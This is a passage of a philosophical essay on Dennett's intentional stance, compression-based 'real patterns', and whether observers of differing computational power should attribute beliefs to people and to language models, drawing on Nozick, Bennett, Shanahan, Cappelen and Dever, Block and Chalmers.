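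The result also depends on what is being described. If the data are only the moves, listing a 40-move game with about 30 legal choices per move takes roughly 200 bits. The starting picture takes 10^13 bits, so it doesn't compress them. Dennett reckoned that the intentional stance can usually rule out ninety percent of the legal moves, which saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, per move and about 130 bits per game. Stating the rules of chess and what makes a move sensible takes more bits than that, but they need to be stated only once for many games. So the intentional description passes the test here even if computing time isn't counted, unless the observer already knows the starting picture, as Nozick's Martians do.

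### Too many patterns, or too few

Some critics think Dennett's test lets in too much. In a 2007 book, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross added that a real pattern must not be redundant. It must support predictions about unseen cases, and no more economical pattern may already support the same predictions. They measured economy by the number of steps the shortest program takes, and they counted only predictions that a physically possible device could make. A being with unlimited computation is probably not such a device, so on their account the Laplacean predictor's predictions may not count.

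Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, showed that this definition counts some redundant patterns as real. They imagined three random strings of 200 megabytes each, joined end to end and then repeated once, to make 1,200 megabytes of data. The first string is a real pattern in the data because it occurs twice. If 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are attached to it, the longer string is plainly redundant. It still meets the definition, because it carries information about the data and nothing shorter than itself reconstructs the data in full.

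In their repair, a pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P that meets two conditions. Once someone has P, adding Q does not shorten the description of the data any further, and P is simpler than Q. In symbols, with K(D|P) for the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when given P,

K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

They measured simplicity by program length, so they dropped the charge for time.

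In the case of Nozick's Martians, let P be the full physical description and Q a description in terms of beliefs. The first condition holds because Q adds nothing once one has P. The second fails because P is vastly longer than Q, so the Martians' physics cannot make belief dispensable. The formula therefore favours Dennett, provided the belief description shortens the data at all. But the principle behind the repair favours Nozick, because it was to admit only patterns that a complete reconstruction of the data requires, and the Martians can reconstruct everything without beliefs.

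Tyler Millhouse, in *Really Real Patterns* (2022), applied the compression test to the interpretation instead of the data. The observer of the chess machine needs a scheme that matches glider streams to moves. A long enough scheme could match ripples on a pond to a game of chess by listing the move each ripple stands for, but the game would then come entirely from the list. Millhouse proposed that a system really has a pattern when a short program can compute the interpretation. A Santa Fe Institute article gives his example of a spurious pattern, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. They did it to warn neuroscientists against over-interpreting such data. An agent that books Tuesday flights does well on Millhouse's test, because a short rule gets from its bookings to "it thinks the meeting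 is on Tuesday".

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thought that no criterion for real patterns would work, because anyone can split any data into any pattern plus a remainder by subtracting the pattern and calling what is left noise. Oceanographers do something like this with the height of the sea. They find an ellipsoid, which they explain by the earth's rotation, then broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, then local variations due to tides and currents. The simple ellipsoid leaves large errors and the complicated local patterns leave small ones, as with Jones's and Brown's patterns.

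McAllister's main argument against compression was that how well a pattern compresses data depends partly on the accompanying noise. If one cause produces a real pattern in an experiment, an experimenter could change everything else that affects the measurements so that a bogus pattern compresses the results better. He concluded that all patterns in data are evidence of some structure in the world. This argument weakens Ladyman and Ross's position more than Dennett's, because Dennett never wanted the choice of pattern to be independent of the observer's purposes. A similar problem could arise with AI systems. Ascribing beliefs might compress a model's behaviour on one set of tasks but not on another, where something else drives the answers, so researchers would need to vary the tasks widely before drawing any conclusion.

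### One trillion bits of weights

Stating the weights of a language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes 1.12 trillion bits. Given the prompts and the random seed, the weights reproduce the model's output, so they are the equivalent of the starting picture in Life. But listing a token from a vocabulary of about 129,000 takes at most 17 bits, so the weights don't compress the output until the model has written at least 66 billion tokens. Listing one user's conversations for a day takes far fewer bits than stating the weights.

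A belief description would predict something coarser than the model's words, such as what the model recommends or which of two answers it gives. Suppose researchers describe 100 patients to the model and ask ten yes-or-no questions about each. Listing the 1,000 answers takes 1,000 bits. The belief description gives one degree of belief per patient, as Smolin and Wilder's tool does. If four bits are enough for each number, the beliefs take 400 bits. If the rule that turns a belief into ten answers takes another 100, that leaves 500 bits for the exceptions. By the formula for the dots, the exceptions take 500 bits when 11% of the answers are wrong, so the belief description must get more than 89% right to be shorter than the list. If it gets 95% right, it takes 786 bits in total, 214 fewer than the list.

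With only two questions per patient, there would be 200 answers to list and still 400 bits of beliefs, so the belief description would save nothing even if it were perfectly accurate. A belief has to account for many answers before it is worth ascribing. The belief description must also be shorter than descriptions that don't mention belief. If the model says "yes" 90% of the time, then "it nearly always says yes" describes the 1,000 answers in about 470 bits, and the belief description would be longer even if it made no mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out how well belief descriptions predict actual models.

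Predicting from the weights would avoid these mistakes, but running them takes on the order of 70 billion multiplications per token, compared with a few for the belief rule. When the company releases a new version, the old weights no longer describe its product, while the belief rule may still work.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs x and produce outputs y. A device is any rule that gives the next output, or the odds of each output, from what has happened so far. An agent has a goal and takes the best action for reaching it, apart from occasional random slips. The observer considers many devices and works out how probable they make the observed behaviour on average, weighting each by how plausible it was to begin with. Call this M_d, and call the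 corresponding figure for agents M_g. If the observer starts with even odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

This is the compression test in another form, because an event of probability P takes about −log₂ P bits to describe. Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. Their results, converted into bits, can be compared with a plain list of the moves, which takes two bits per move because there are four directions.

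| Behaviour | Plain list | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 moves in circles | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| 66 moves to the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| 100 random moves | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The agent description of the circling triangle is longer than a list of its moves. The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough, but the agent description was still the shortest. Neither the agent description nor the device description compressed the random moves. The formula only compares agents with devices, and it gave a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle was a device, even though the device description was no shorter than the list.

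These experiments test only half of the intentional stance, because the calculation assumes that the triangle always knows where the walls and balloons are. The observer therefore infers what the triangle wants but never what it believes. An agent that booked a Tuesday flight because nobody told it the meeting had moved would just look clumsy. The general theory allows agents to learn and to have an imperfect picture of their surroundings. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) later found that one may always attribute beliefs that update by a version of Bayes' rule when cognition is unbounded, but not always when it is bounded.

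The verdict also depends heavily on what the observer assumes beforehand. In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Describing its path took 93 bits if it was treated as a device, 133 if it was treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, and 44 if it was treated as an agent that might switch goals. An observer who assumed that agents never switch goals would therefore be almost certain that the triangle was a device, while one who allowed for switching would be almost certain that it was an agent. The even starting odds matter too. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1, but someone who had begun by thinking that one moving thing in 10,000 was an agent would still put the probability at only 9%.

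The comparison also depends on how the observer counts computation. If only program length counts, the observer can write a planner, a program that takes any goal and works out the best actions, and include it in a device description. The observer can then redescribe any agent as a device, so the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of the planner, however much the system does. If running time counts too, the device description is penalized for all the planner's calculations, but the agent description is not penalized for planning. Orseau and colleagues noticed that everything may then look like an agent. One correction they suggested was to double the penalty for the length of the goal, but it is hard to see why double should be the right amount.

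They gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose main network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But only someone who can find winning moves can use that sentence to predict what the network will play. A superhuman interpreter could find them, so the short description would be more useful to it than to us. It would presumably also have a planner already, and would need little extra to describe the network as a device. Which description it preferred would depend on how much memory and time it had to spare.

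## The view that belief exists only for limited observers

If the best description of a system depends on how much memory and computing time the observer has, perhaps whether it has beliefs does too. On this view, having beliefs is like being camouflaged. A moth that is invisible to a bird may be obvious to an animal with sharper senses, and there is no further fact about whether it is really hard to see. Likewise, people would have beliefs relative to other people but not relative to a Laplacean predictor.

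### From the lectern to the Martian

The argument starts from Dennett's own reason for denying that a lectern has beliefs, which is that attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict.

1. A system has beliefs only if treating it as a rational agent gives an observer predictive power that the observer would otherwise lack.
2. People cannot predict much of what a stockbroker does unless they treat him as a rational agent.
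3. A Laplacean Martian can predict everything he does from physics.
4. So the stockbroker has beliefs for us and none for the Martian.
5. Nothing makes our standpoint the correct one, so there is no further fact about whether he really has beliefs.

Much ordinary practice fits this argument. People stop saying that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold once they know how it works. Dennett blamed "human epistemic frailty" when clever engineers slipped into such talk about a space probe. Someone who holds the limited-observer view can ask why attributing beliefs to a stockbroker isn't the same frailty on a larger scale.

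Randomness sometimes depends on the observer in this way. When a company's software samples a token, the draw is random to the user, but anyone with the seed can calculate it in advance. Once we have said who knows the seed, it seems pointless to ask whether the token was really random.

The view has a strange consequence, though. If a neuroscientist learned to predict her husband's behaviour from his brain activity alone, he would stop having beliefs for her, although nothing about him had changed. Defenders can reply that a moth likewise stops being camouflaged for someone who buys a better camera. But the moth's colouring still matches the bark, whoever is looking, and this match explains why so many birds miss it. Something about the husband may similarly stay the same and explain why talk of his beliefs works so well for everyone else.

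### From "useful" to "would succeed"

Dennett thought the intentional stance would succeed with him whether or not anyone needed it. This amounts to giving up premise 1.

Dennett's astrology example shows that a method of prediction can succeed without being needed. Astrology doesn't work, but if some people's lives did go as their horoscopes foretold, Dennett said, we could call those people "astrological systems". Whether someone was an astrological system would be a fact about that person. A physicist who could predict the person's life from particles wouldn't need the horoscope, but it would still come true.

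He then defined particular beliefs in the same way. To believe that it is raining is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. Each interpretation is a list of beliefs and desires, and it is compared only with other such lists. The Martian's physics isn't one of these lists, so its predictive success cannot show that the stockbroker has no beliefs or desires.

But the new test seems to count Dennett's lectern as a believer. Anyone who predicts that the lectern will stay at what it believes is the centre of the civilised world will always be right. Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it as a believer told us nothing that we did not already know.

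The word "voluminously" in Dennett's definition of a believer can exclude the lectern, but it doesn't exclude planets, which have no beliefs. The lectern story yields the same prediction over and over, whereas treating the stockbroker as rational yields thousands of different ones. A story in which a planet "wants" to follow a certain ellipse and "knows" where it is on it also predicts a different position for every night of the next century.

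The problem with the planet story is that all its predictions come from the ellipse. If we delete the wanting and knowing, we keep every prediction and have a shorter description. The same goes for the lectern, since "it stays where it is" gives us every prediction that the story about the civilised world does. If we delete the stockbroker's beliefs and desires, we lose the predictions unless we add something enormously longer, such as the state of every particle in his body. This comparison is between descriptions, so it comes out the same for every observer, unless we also count running time and have to decide how much delay the observer can tolerate. Dennett therefore has an objective way to exclude the lectern, but it depends on comparing rival descriptions as well as on whether the strategy would succeed.

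The strategy's success also comes in degrees. Dennett accepted that it sometimes gives no clear answer, as when people deceive themselves, and he compared this with trying to draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. He thought that in such cases there is objectively no fact about exactly what the person believes.

### The Martian who calculates every alternative

Dennett's first reply to Nozick assumed that the Martians might not see that the stockbroker could have ordered his shares by moving his fingers differently. But a being that can calculate what will happen can presumably also calculate what would have happened. It could list every way of placing the order that would have had the same effect on the market. It would then seem to lack only our phrase "ordering 500 shares of General Motors", which is a convenient name for the items on its list.

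The Martian needs some way to decide what goes on the list. No two of these cases have exactly the same physical effects. Different finger movements push the air differently, and a week later countless molecules on Wall Street will be in different places. To count two cases as the same, the Martian has to ignore some differences and not others. It might count two futures as the same whenever the ink marks on the tape have the same shapes. It would then be grouping events, as we do, but without mentioning beliefs or even shares.

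People are already in this Martian's position with a program that plays noughts and crosses. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so an engineer can print a table of the program's reply to each one. Suppose a reader memorised the whole table but never noticed that the program blocks whenever its opponent threatens to complete a line, unless it can win at once. She could predict every move, but she would have overlooked something that a better memory would not have helped her notice. This favours Dennett over the view that patterns exist only for those who cannot keep track of all the details.

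However, she overlooked blocking, which someone can describe without saying that the program believes anything. The story of Mrs Gardner's telephone call has the same weakness. Suppose a person watches a rock rolling down a rugged slope, sees nothing on which it could get stuck, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate one bounce after another would find this success as magical as the forecast about the wine, because it can't reason from what would happen on all the different paths. Since rocks have no beliefs, the Martian could acquire that ability and stop being puzzled by the rock without learning anything about minds. To show that the Martian misses belief in particular, Dennett needs an argument that only belief groups the right cases together.

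### What chemistry leaves ungrouped

Bennett supplied much of this argument. He asked why anyone should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants, given that chemical explanations rest on wider and deeper principles, and he considered four possible answers:

- Chemistry cannot explain some of the movements.
- Thoughts and wants group together episodes that chemistry leaves apart.
- We often don't know the chemical explanation.
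- We need no justification, because we are free to look at the animal however we like.

Bennett said nobody now believes that some of the movements have no chemical explanation. On the limited-observer view, in effect, our only justification for explaining them by beliefs is that we don't know the chemistry, and the Martian does know it. Bennett thought Dennett sometimes relied on ignorance too, and often wrote as though he needed no justification at all. He thought Dennett should have relied on grouping, which still applies when someone knows all the chemistry.

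Bennett described a simple sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That rule describes everything the creature does, so there is no reason to say that it wants food or thinks food is near. No such rule describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, because food may be the only thing that links the situations it is in to the movements it makes.

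A Martian could object that "getting food" is not a mental notion, since it can be defined physically, as certain matter entering the gut. Bennett replies by appealing to the animal's mistakes. An animal that usually catches flies may sometimes snap at a piece of bark of about the same size and shape. The bark isn't food, so this case falls outside the group of situations where the animal could get food. Bennett therefore widens the group to include situations that are relevantly similar to those, given the animal's senses. This brings in how things appear to the animal, and describing that is well on the way to describing what it believes.

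He used the same method to decide which belief or desire to attribute. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want the others to think there is a leopard nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. If it also cries out when the others could use the information in different ways, and climbing is not always one of them, then what its cries have in common is that they inform the others about leopards.

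The Martian could form these groups by calculating which situations affect the animal in the same way. It could put the fly and the bark together and leave out a fly that the animal cannot see. But if it used this grouping to explain what the animal does next, it would be attributing something very like belief under another name. If it never formed the grouping, it could predict each snap but could not generalize about the snaps.

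So the Martian can make the grouping, but Bennett didn't show that it has any reason to. He wrote that we have a reason to adopt the unified view if it answers to our interests, gives us a kind of understanding, and lets us make predictions we could not otherwise make. The Martian can already make all the predictions, but it may still want the understanding, because a being without limits can still be curious about what an animal's meals have in common. This weakens the limited-observer view, since whether someone uses belief talk may depend on what they want to know rather than how much they can calculate.

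### Temperature and the super-physicist

Beim Graben objected to premise 3. He argued that physics doesn't work the way Nozick's story assumes, and that even Martian super-physicists would have needed to develop statistical physics and the study of fluids.

His account relies on contextual emergence, in which a lower level of description provides necessary but not sufficient conditions for a higher one. An observer has to add a context by deciding what matters and what to ignore, and the resulting description must be stable. Temperature is the standard example. A complete list of the positions and momenta of the molecules in a gas doesn't include thermal equilibrium. Physicists add that concept, along with the rule that two systems in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other, and this sorts systems into groups that share a temperature.

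The appeal to statistical physics is not very effective against Nozick's Martians. Working physicists certainly need statistical physics, but Nozick gave his Martians unlimited powers of calculation, and a being that can follow every molecule doesn't need it. The appeal works better as an analogy. Describing a bath by its temperature means ignoring most of what its molecules are doing, but few people would conclude that the bath is hot only for those who can't track them, and the water would still burn a Martian who never mentioned temperature.

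But beim Graben's account gives the observer a larger role than Dennett's does. He grounds the objectivity of such patterns in the observer's ability to match patterns and their view of what is relevant, which is close to the limited-observer view. To make belief objective, he requires that an attribution of belief, like a law of nature, still hold when one observer is exchanged for another. True believers must be able to attribute beliefs to themselves. If Alice treats Bob as a believer, Bob must be able to treat Alice as one. If Bob also treats Carol as a believer, Alice must be able to treat Carol as one too.

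This condition excludes the magnetic "snakes", which do not interpret anyone. It would probably also exclude dogs and human babies, although most people would say that a dog believes its dinner is coming. Exchanging observers does not help with the Martian either. If Martians who do not attribute beliefs count as observers, the attribution fails when one of them is the observer. If only observers who already use the intentional stance count, their agreement is unsurprising.

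### Predicting a model by running it

Developers of language models already have part of the Martian's power, because they can run a copy of a model to get the probability of every possible next token. If the lectern argument were sound, a language model might have beliefs for its users and none for its developers. It would then lose its beliefs for a user who downloaded it and rented enough hardware to run it.

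But the developers are much weaker than the Martian who calculates every alternative, because each run covers only one text. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model will ever tell a patient on blood thinners to take aspirin. The developers test it on 10,000 questions drawn at random from those that such patients ask, and it never gives that advice. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 questions is (1 − r)^10,000. This falls to 5% when r is about 0.0003, so they can be fairly confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 questions in 10,000. The model could still give up to about 300 dangerous answers in a million questions.

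The estimate also applies only to questions like those in the sample. If the sample included no patients who use an unfamiliar brand name or write in Portuguese, the estimate is little help in predicting how the model will answer them. To predict that without more runs, the developers need to know something general about the model, such as that it recognises aspirin under other names and treats bleeding as a danger to these patients. Knowing this may or may not amount to attributing beliefs to the model, but the developers can't get it from the output probabilities alone.

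Running a copy also doesn't explain why a model gives an answer. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deflating Deflationism* that early or smaller models often replied "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. In the Bible, Noah built the Ark. A copy would give the probability of "two" but would not show whether the model has the story wrong or fails to notice the wrong name, as people often do when they give the same answer. To find out, a researcher would have to ask other questions, such as who built the Ark.

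A copy is convenient for this because a researcher can ask it a thousand questions from the same starting point without any of them influencing the next. But somebody has to choose the questions with rival explanations in mind and decide which explanation the answers support.

A model's behavior may have an explanation that doesn't involve beliefs. For example, language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explained that the software may break the word into pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. They compared this to a limit on perception. This is a design-stance explanation, and running the model a million times on the same question would not reveal it. So even if a copy of a model predicts its behavior without explaining it, that is no argument for attributing beliefs to the model.

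Being able to predict a system by using a copy of it is not evidence that the system lacks beliefs. If we had a perfect replica of the stockbroker, we could show it the morning newspaper, watch whether it bought shares, and predict that he would do the same, without thinking about what he believed. Nobody would conclude from this that he had no beliefs. If he had any, the replica would have them too, and they would be part of the reason the prediction came true. The same goes for a language model. Whatever states lead it to its answers are also in the copy, so a developer who uses the copy to make predictions relies on those states without describing them.

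### Whether belief talk is shorthand

Developers do say that their models know or think things. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compared this with saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park. He called such talk useful shorthand for complex processes whose details we don't know or care about, and harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask a watch to get the time right next time. He thought the same held for language models so long as everyone understood that it was shorthand, but he worried that with systems this powerful "things can get a little blurry".

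For phones and watches, this is quite close to the limited-observer view, since the words stand in for details that the speaker lacks. But Shanahan's reasons for denying that language models literally have beliefs are different. He pointed out that a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire" by the same process of producing likely words, which doesn't distinguish a real astronaut from an imaginary hobbit. He held that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can update them in light of evidence from it, and that a model by itself cannot. This test doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, so if he was right, a Martian and a child should reach the same verdict.

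Shanahan illustrated the point with Alice, who asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. In casual conversation she may say that both knew, but Shanahan thought the chatbot knew only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

He distinguished the model from the larger system in which it runs. He thought it was a category mistake to say that the bare model knows where Burundi is. The claim at least made sense for a whole chatbot, though it was false of a simple one. He found the intentional stance more compelling for a system that regularly consulted outside sources and corrected itself, and he thought a robot that acted in the world was even more like us. Even then he urged caution, noting that the robots of the time used language for only a small range of tasks.

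The flight agent that booked Ana's trip meets more of these conditions than the chatbot Shanahan described, since it changes its plans when it reads that a meeting has moved or a flight is full. But it learned language from text and not by growing up among other speakers, which also mattered to him. Still, he did not claim that a system built on a language model could never deserve to be described as having beliefs. He explained in a footnote that, when he asked whether something "really" knows, he was asking whether we would still want to use the word once we had learned more about how the thing works, and was not assuming that there is a deep fact of the matter. A superhuman interpreter would know everything about how a flight agent works, and it might still want to use the word if it cared about the things that Bennett's groupings bring out.

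### "Just" autocomplete

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that believes, wants and plans. They begin with critics who call language models "just autocomplete". Showing that something is autocomplete doesn't show that it is nothing more, just as showing that a hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen doesn't show that it is worthless.

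Cappelen and Dever also consider a more careful version, in which the critic adds that statistical text prediction fully explains everything the system does. This is the Martian's argument applied to AI. They reply that nobody has produced such an explanation for language models or for human brains. They also argue that the critic must either count understanding and answering questions among the things the system does, which admits that it understands, or exclude them, which assumes from the start that it has no such abilities.

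The dilemma seems too quick. A critic can begin with the text that the model writes, which both sides accept, and ask whether anything else is needed to explain it, without denying that the model understands. This follows a rule of Dennett's, which Bennett endorsed, that we should not attribute mental states when we can explain the facts as well without them. But the critic then has to show that the low-level explanation does as well. The arithmetic gives each token separately, and it doesn't show what an answer in English has in common with an equivalent answer in French. So Cappelen and Dever are right that a low-level description doesn't show the absence of cognition, though Bennett's argument about grouping supports this better than their dilemma does.

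Cappelen and Dever's case that ChatGPT has beliefs starts from users' observation that it understands and answers their questions. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Cappelen and Dever trust users' observations because they think people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and if pressed they would put our reliability well above 99%. They say that ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, at most fooled some people briefly.

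A defender of the limited-observer view would say that our record of recognising minds comes from a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever raise the worry that we may be good at recognising people rather than minds. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. But authors write those creatures to have minds, so this is weak evidence that we could tell whether an unfamiliar machine had one. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a 2026 response to their book, agrees with them that traditional philosophical views have human assumptions built in, but holds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect such assumptions too.

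Cappelen and Dever have a separate argument against treating belief talk as shorthand. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry will take it back if asked whether refrigerators can really be angry. But someone who says that ChatGPT told him how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions. Their conversations are invented but plausible, and they show that people mean what they say about ChatGPT, but not that it is true. Shanahan might see the same conversations as examples of the blurring he had warned about.

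Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, take a position in between. They argue that ordinary practice gives us a reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models unless we find good evidence against doing so. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness, which they think requires more of a system. They examined arguments based on models' erratic failures and arguments based on how their behaviour comes about, and found neither kind decisive.

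On this approach, a developer's ability to predict a model's behavior by running it is not evidence against the model having beliefs, because it doesn't show that predictions based on beliefs would fail. But suppose a model said that Burundi is south of Rwanda, then sent a driver north when planning a drive from Rwanda to Burundi. That would be evidence against the model having that belief, for a Martian as much as for Alice, even though the Martian would have known about the mistake in advance.

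## The view that a look inside would settle it, by finding beliefs or by replacing them

A model that answered "Burundi" and then sent the driver north would leave its developers unsure what it believed. They could ask it more questions, or they could look inside it, since they can read every number it contains. Many people would expect the look inside to settle the question, as a scan can when doctors disagree about symptoms. Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland shared that expectation, though they held opposite views of belief. Fodor thought scientists would find beliefs in the head, while Churchland thought they would find something better there and then give up talk of beliefs. If either was right, a superhuman interpreter would mainly need good instruments to settle the question.

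### Sentences in the brain

Fodor held that people think in a language of thought, a system of symbols in the brain that combine roughly as words combine into sentences. On this view, someone believes that the shop is shut when they have a structure of these symbols that means the shop is shut, and it plays the role of a belief rather than a wish. Dennett called this "industrial-strength Realism" and joked that the view needed a "syntactoscope", an instrument that could read the brain's sentences by their form alone.

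Dennett's frames of dots illustrate the view. The program that drew them started with perfect squares and added noise. As Dennett read him, Fodor thought behaviour arises in the same way, from definite beliefs that look blurred because people forget and misspeak and observers make mistakes. Anyone who could read the program would see the squares exactly, so on this view an interpreter with better instruments would see our beliefs more sharply than we do. If it found no belief structures inside a system, that system would have no beliefs, however well attributing beliefs to it predicted its behaviour.

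In *True Believers*, Dennett gave what he thought was the best simple argument for a language of thought. Engineers who try to make a system slightly more capable, say by having it recognise ten per cent more words, tend to find that its insides must grow many times over. The brain has somehow escaped this problem, since it is compact and fast yet keeps learning new vocabularies and theories almost without limit. Human language is the only model we have of a system that does so much with so few parts, so perhaps the brain uses something similar. Dennett thought this was a good reason to pursue the hypothesis, and he expected some loose version of it to prove correct, but he denied that it had to be true.

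One reason for caution is that talking makes our beliefs and desires look more like sentences than they are. Dennett imagined a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply, "Yes sir. How many?" He thought we meet milder demands like this every day without noticing, and so put our wants and convictions into words more precise than they are. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind describe a man who arrives at his office and says he has left his keycard at home. His behaviour would fit many beliefs about where it is, such as on the bed, in the cupboard or in his coat pocket, and they doubt that there is always a deeper fact about which one he holds. Fodor could reply that the sentence in the man's brain is "it is at home", which is no more precise than what he said aloud.

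### A table of answers and a body run from Mars

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block proposed a thought experiment meant to show that behaviour alone can't make something a believer. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins like the one it is having, and types the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

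The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a body that looks and acts human but has no working brain. A radio link transmits its nerves' input to a computer on Mars, which sends back instructions for moving the body. Martians have given the computer a vast but finite set of rules for what a typical person with any given history would do in any situation. Treating the body as a rational agent would predict its behavior as well as it predicts anyone's, so by Dennett's definition the body is a true believer, even though it has no mind.

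The tables these cases need could not exist. Even the possible sixteen-token inputs to a model like DeepSeek's outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Smith and colleagues make the same point about GPT-3 and add that an interrogator could easily expose any real machine built this way. Dennett's argument about growth similarly implies that a physically possible system that behaves sensibly over a very wide range of situations has to be economically organised, so its behaviour is evidence of how it is organised inside. He wrote that his apparently shallow test for belief "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer".

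A critic may still think this reply unfair, because Nozick's Martians could not exist either and Dennett answered that objection on its own terms. So we should also ask whether the table would have beliefs if it did exist. Its answers would certainly have a pattern, which "it thinks the shop is shut" would describe much more briefly than a list of the answers. But the machine's entries are independent of one another. If someone rewrote a single entry so that the machine gave a new closing time, every other answer about the shop would stay the same, whereas a person who learns the new time will change when she leaves home and what she tells her neighbour. The machine's answers are consistent only because the programmers, who did have beliefs, made them so. Looking inside therefore matters here, because it shows whose beliefs the pattern comes from.

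Peacocke's case also raises the question of whose beliefs they are. If a living Martian worked the controls, we would say that the Martian had beliefs and was pretending to be human. Similarly, when a person talks to a chatbot on a phone, the replies come out of the phone but the computation takes place in a data centre, and nobody concludes that the phone knows where Burundi is. These examples make it hard to defend the claim that whatever body produces the behaviour is the believer, but they don't establish Fodor's stronger claim that a believer must have sentences in its head.

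### Two patterns, two claims

Dennett thought that people who found it obvious that we have inner sentences were confusing two empirical claims. The first is that behaviour has a real pattern, the one Nozick's Martians missed. The second is that another pattern in the brain, with roughly the same structure, produces the pattern in behaviour. He thought the evidence for the second claim was decent but not overwhelming, and that someone could doubt it without doubting the first.

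In *Real Patterns* Dennett used a different set of dots to explain how behaviour could be so orderly if nothing orderly produced it. A program scattered black dots most thickly around five points and thinned them out gradually between, so there were no edges. Another program then repeatedly placed a small vertical window, three dots high, on the picture at random and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. After enough repetitions the picture had fairly sharp bars much like the bar code's, although no part of the process contained a bar. Dennett thought that words have a similar effect on people. What goes on in the brain may be continuous and complicated, but we have to report it in separate words, which gives it sharp edges.

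He also offered an explanation of why the order exists. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured wings that worked, although no bird contains a statement of those principles. In the same way, a system that evolves or learns may come to follow a sensible rule of thought without storing the rule anywhere.

Dennett used the example of a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" to argue that beliefs of this sort can be causes. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd much more than changing its colour or typeface. Since we can vary what people come to believe and watch the crowd change, he thought we had found a cause by the ordinary standards of experiment.

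On this account, a superhuman interpreter that searched a brain and found no sentences would have refuted Fodor's theory of how belief works, but it wouldn't have shown that anyone lacked beliefs. Dennett also held that we should first find a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts, and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. He thought an inner state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system. If that is right, an interpreter that never looked at behaviour wouldn't know which inner states to call beliefs.

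### Logging a network's thoughts

Fodor had no syntactoscope, but researchers can read and alter every number in a neural network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connected this with a problem from the American philosopher David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis said this was no real-life task, since nobody has all those facts. Chalmers pointed out that researchers nearly do have them for an AI system. He proposed trying to build a thought logger, a program that takes in a description of an AI system's workings and lists its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. For a chess player, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a particular queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and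 then the move itself.

Chalmers thought that finding which concepts are active in a model is not enough. If researchers see that *kill* and *humans* are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to know the model's attitude toward what it represents. A model that assesses loans might represent that a bank often refuses a certain group, and it matters a great deal whether the model takes this to be true or aims to bring it about.

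Unlike Fodor, he doesn't require a language of thought, and he allows for attitudes that fall short of what we ordinarily call belief, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. But he expected the project to take decades, and he listed several reasons why the log could never be complete. A system that believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. And no general method can determine some facts about a program's future, such as whether it will ever stop.

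Another difficulty for the view that the inside decides everything is that, according to the most popular theories, what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. A person on a planet where the seas held some other clear liquid, indistinguishable from water, could be just like one of us inside without having any beliefs about water. Similarly, an interpreter who looked only at the weights could not tell whether a flight agent's states were about real aircraft or about entries in an imitation website. Chalmers suggested including facts about the environment where they are available, and otherwise settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". That would do for many purposes, but the interpreter would have to either look outside the system or give up on saying exactly what its beliefs were about.

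### What a probe finds

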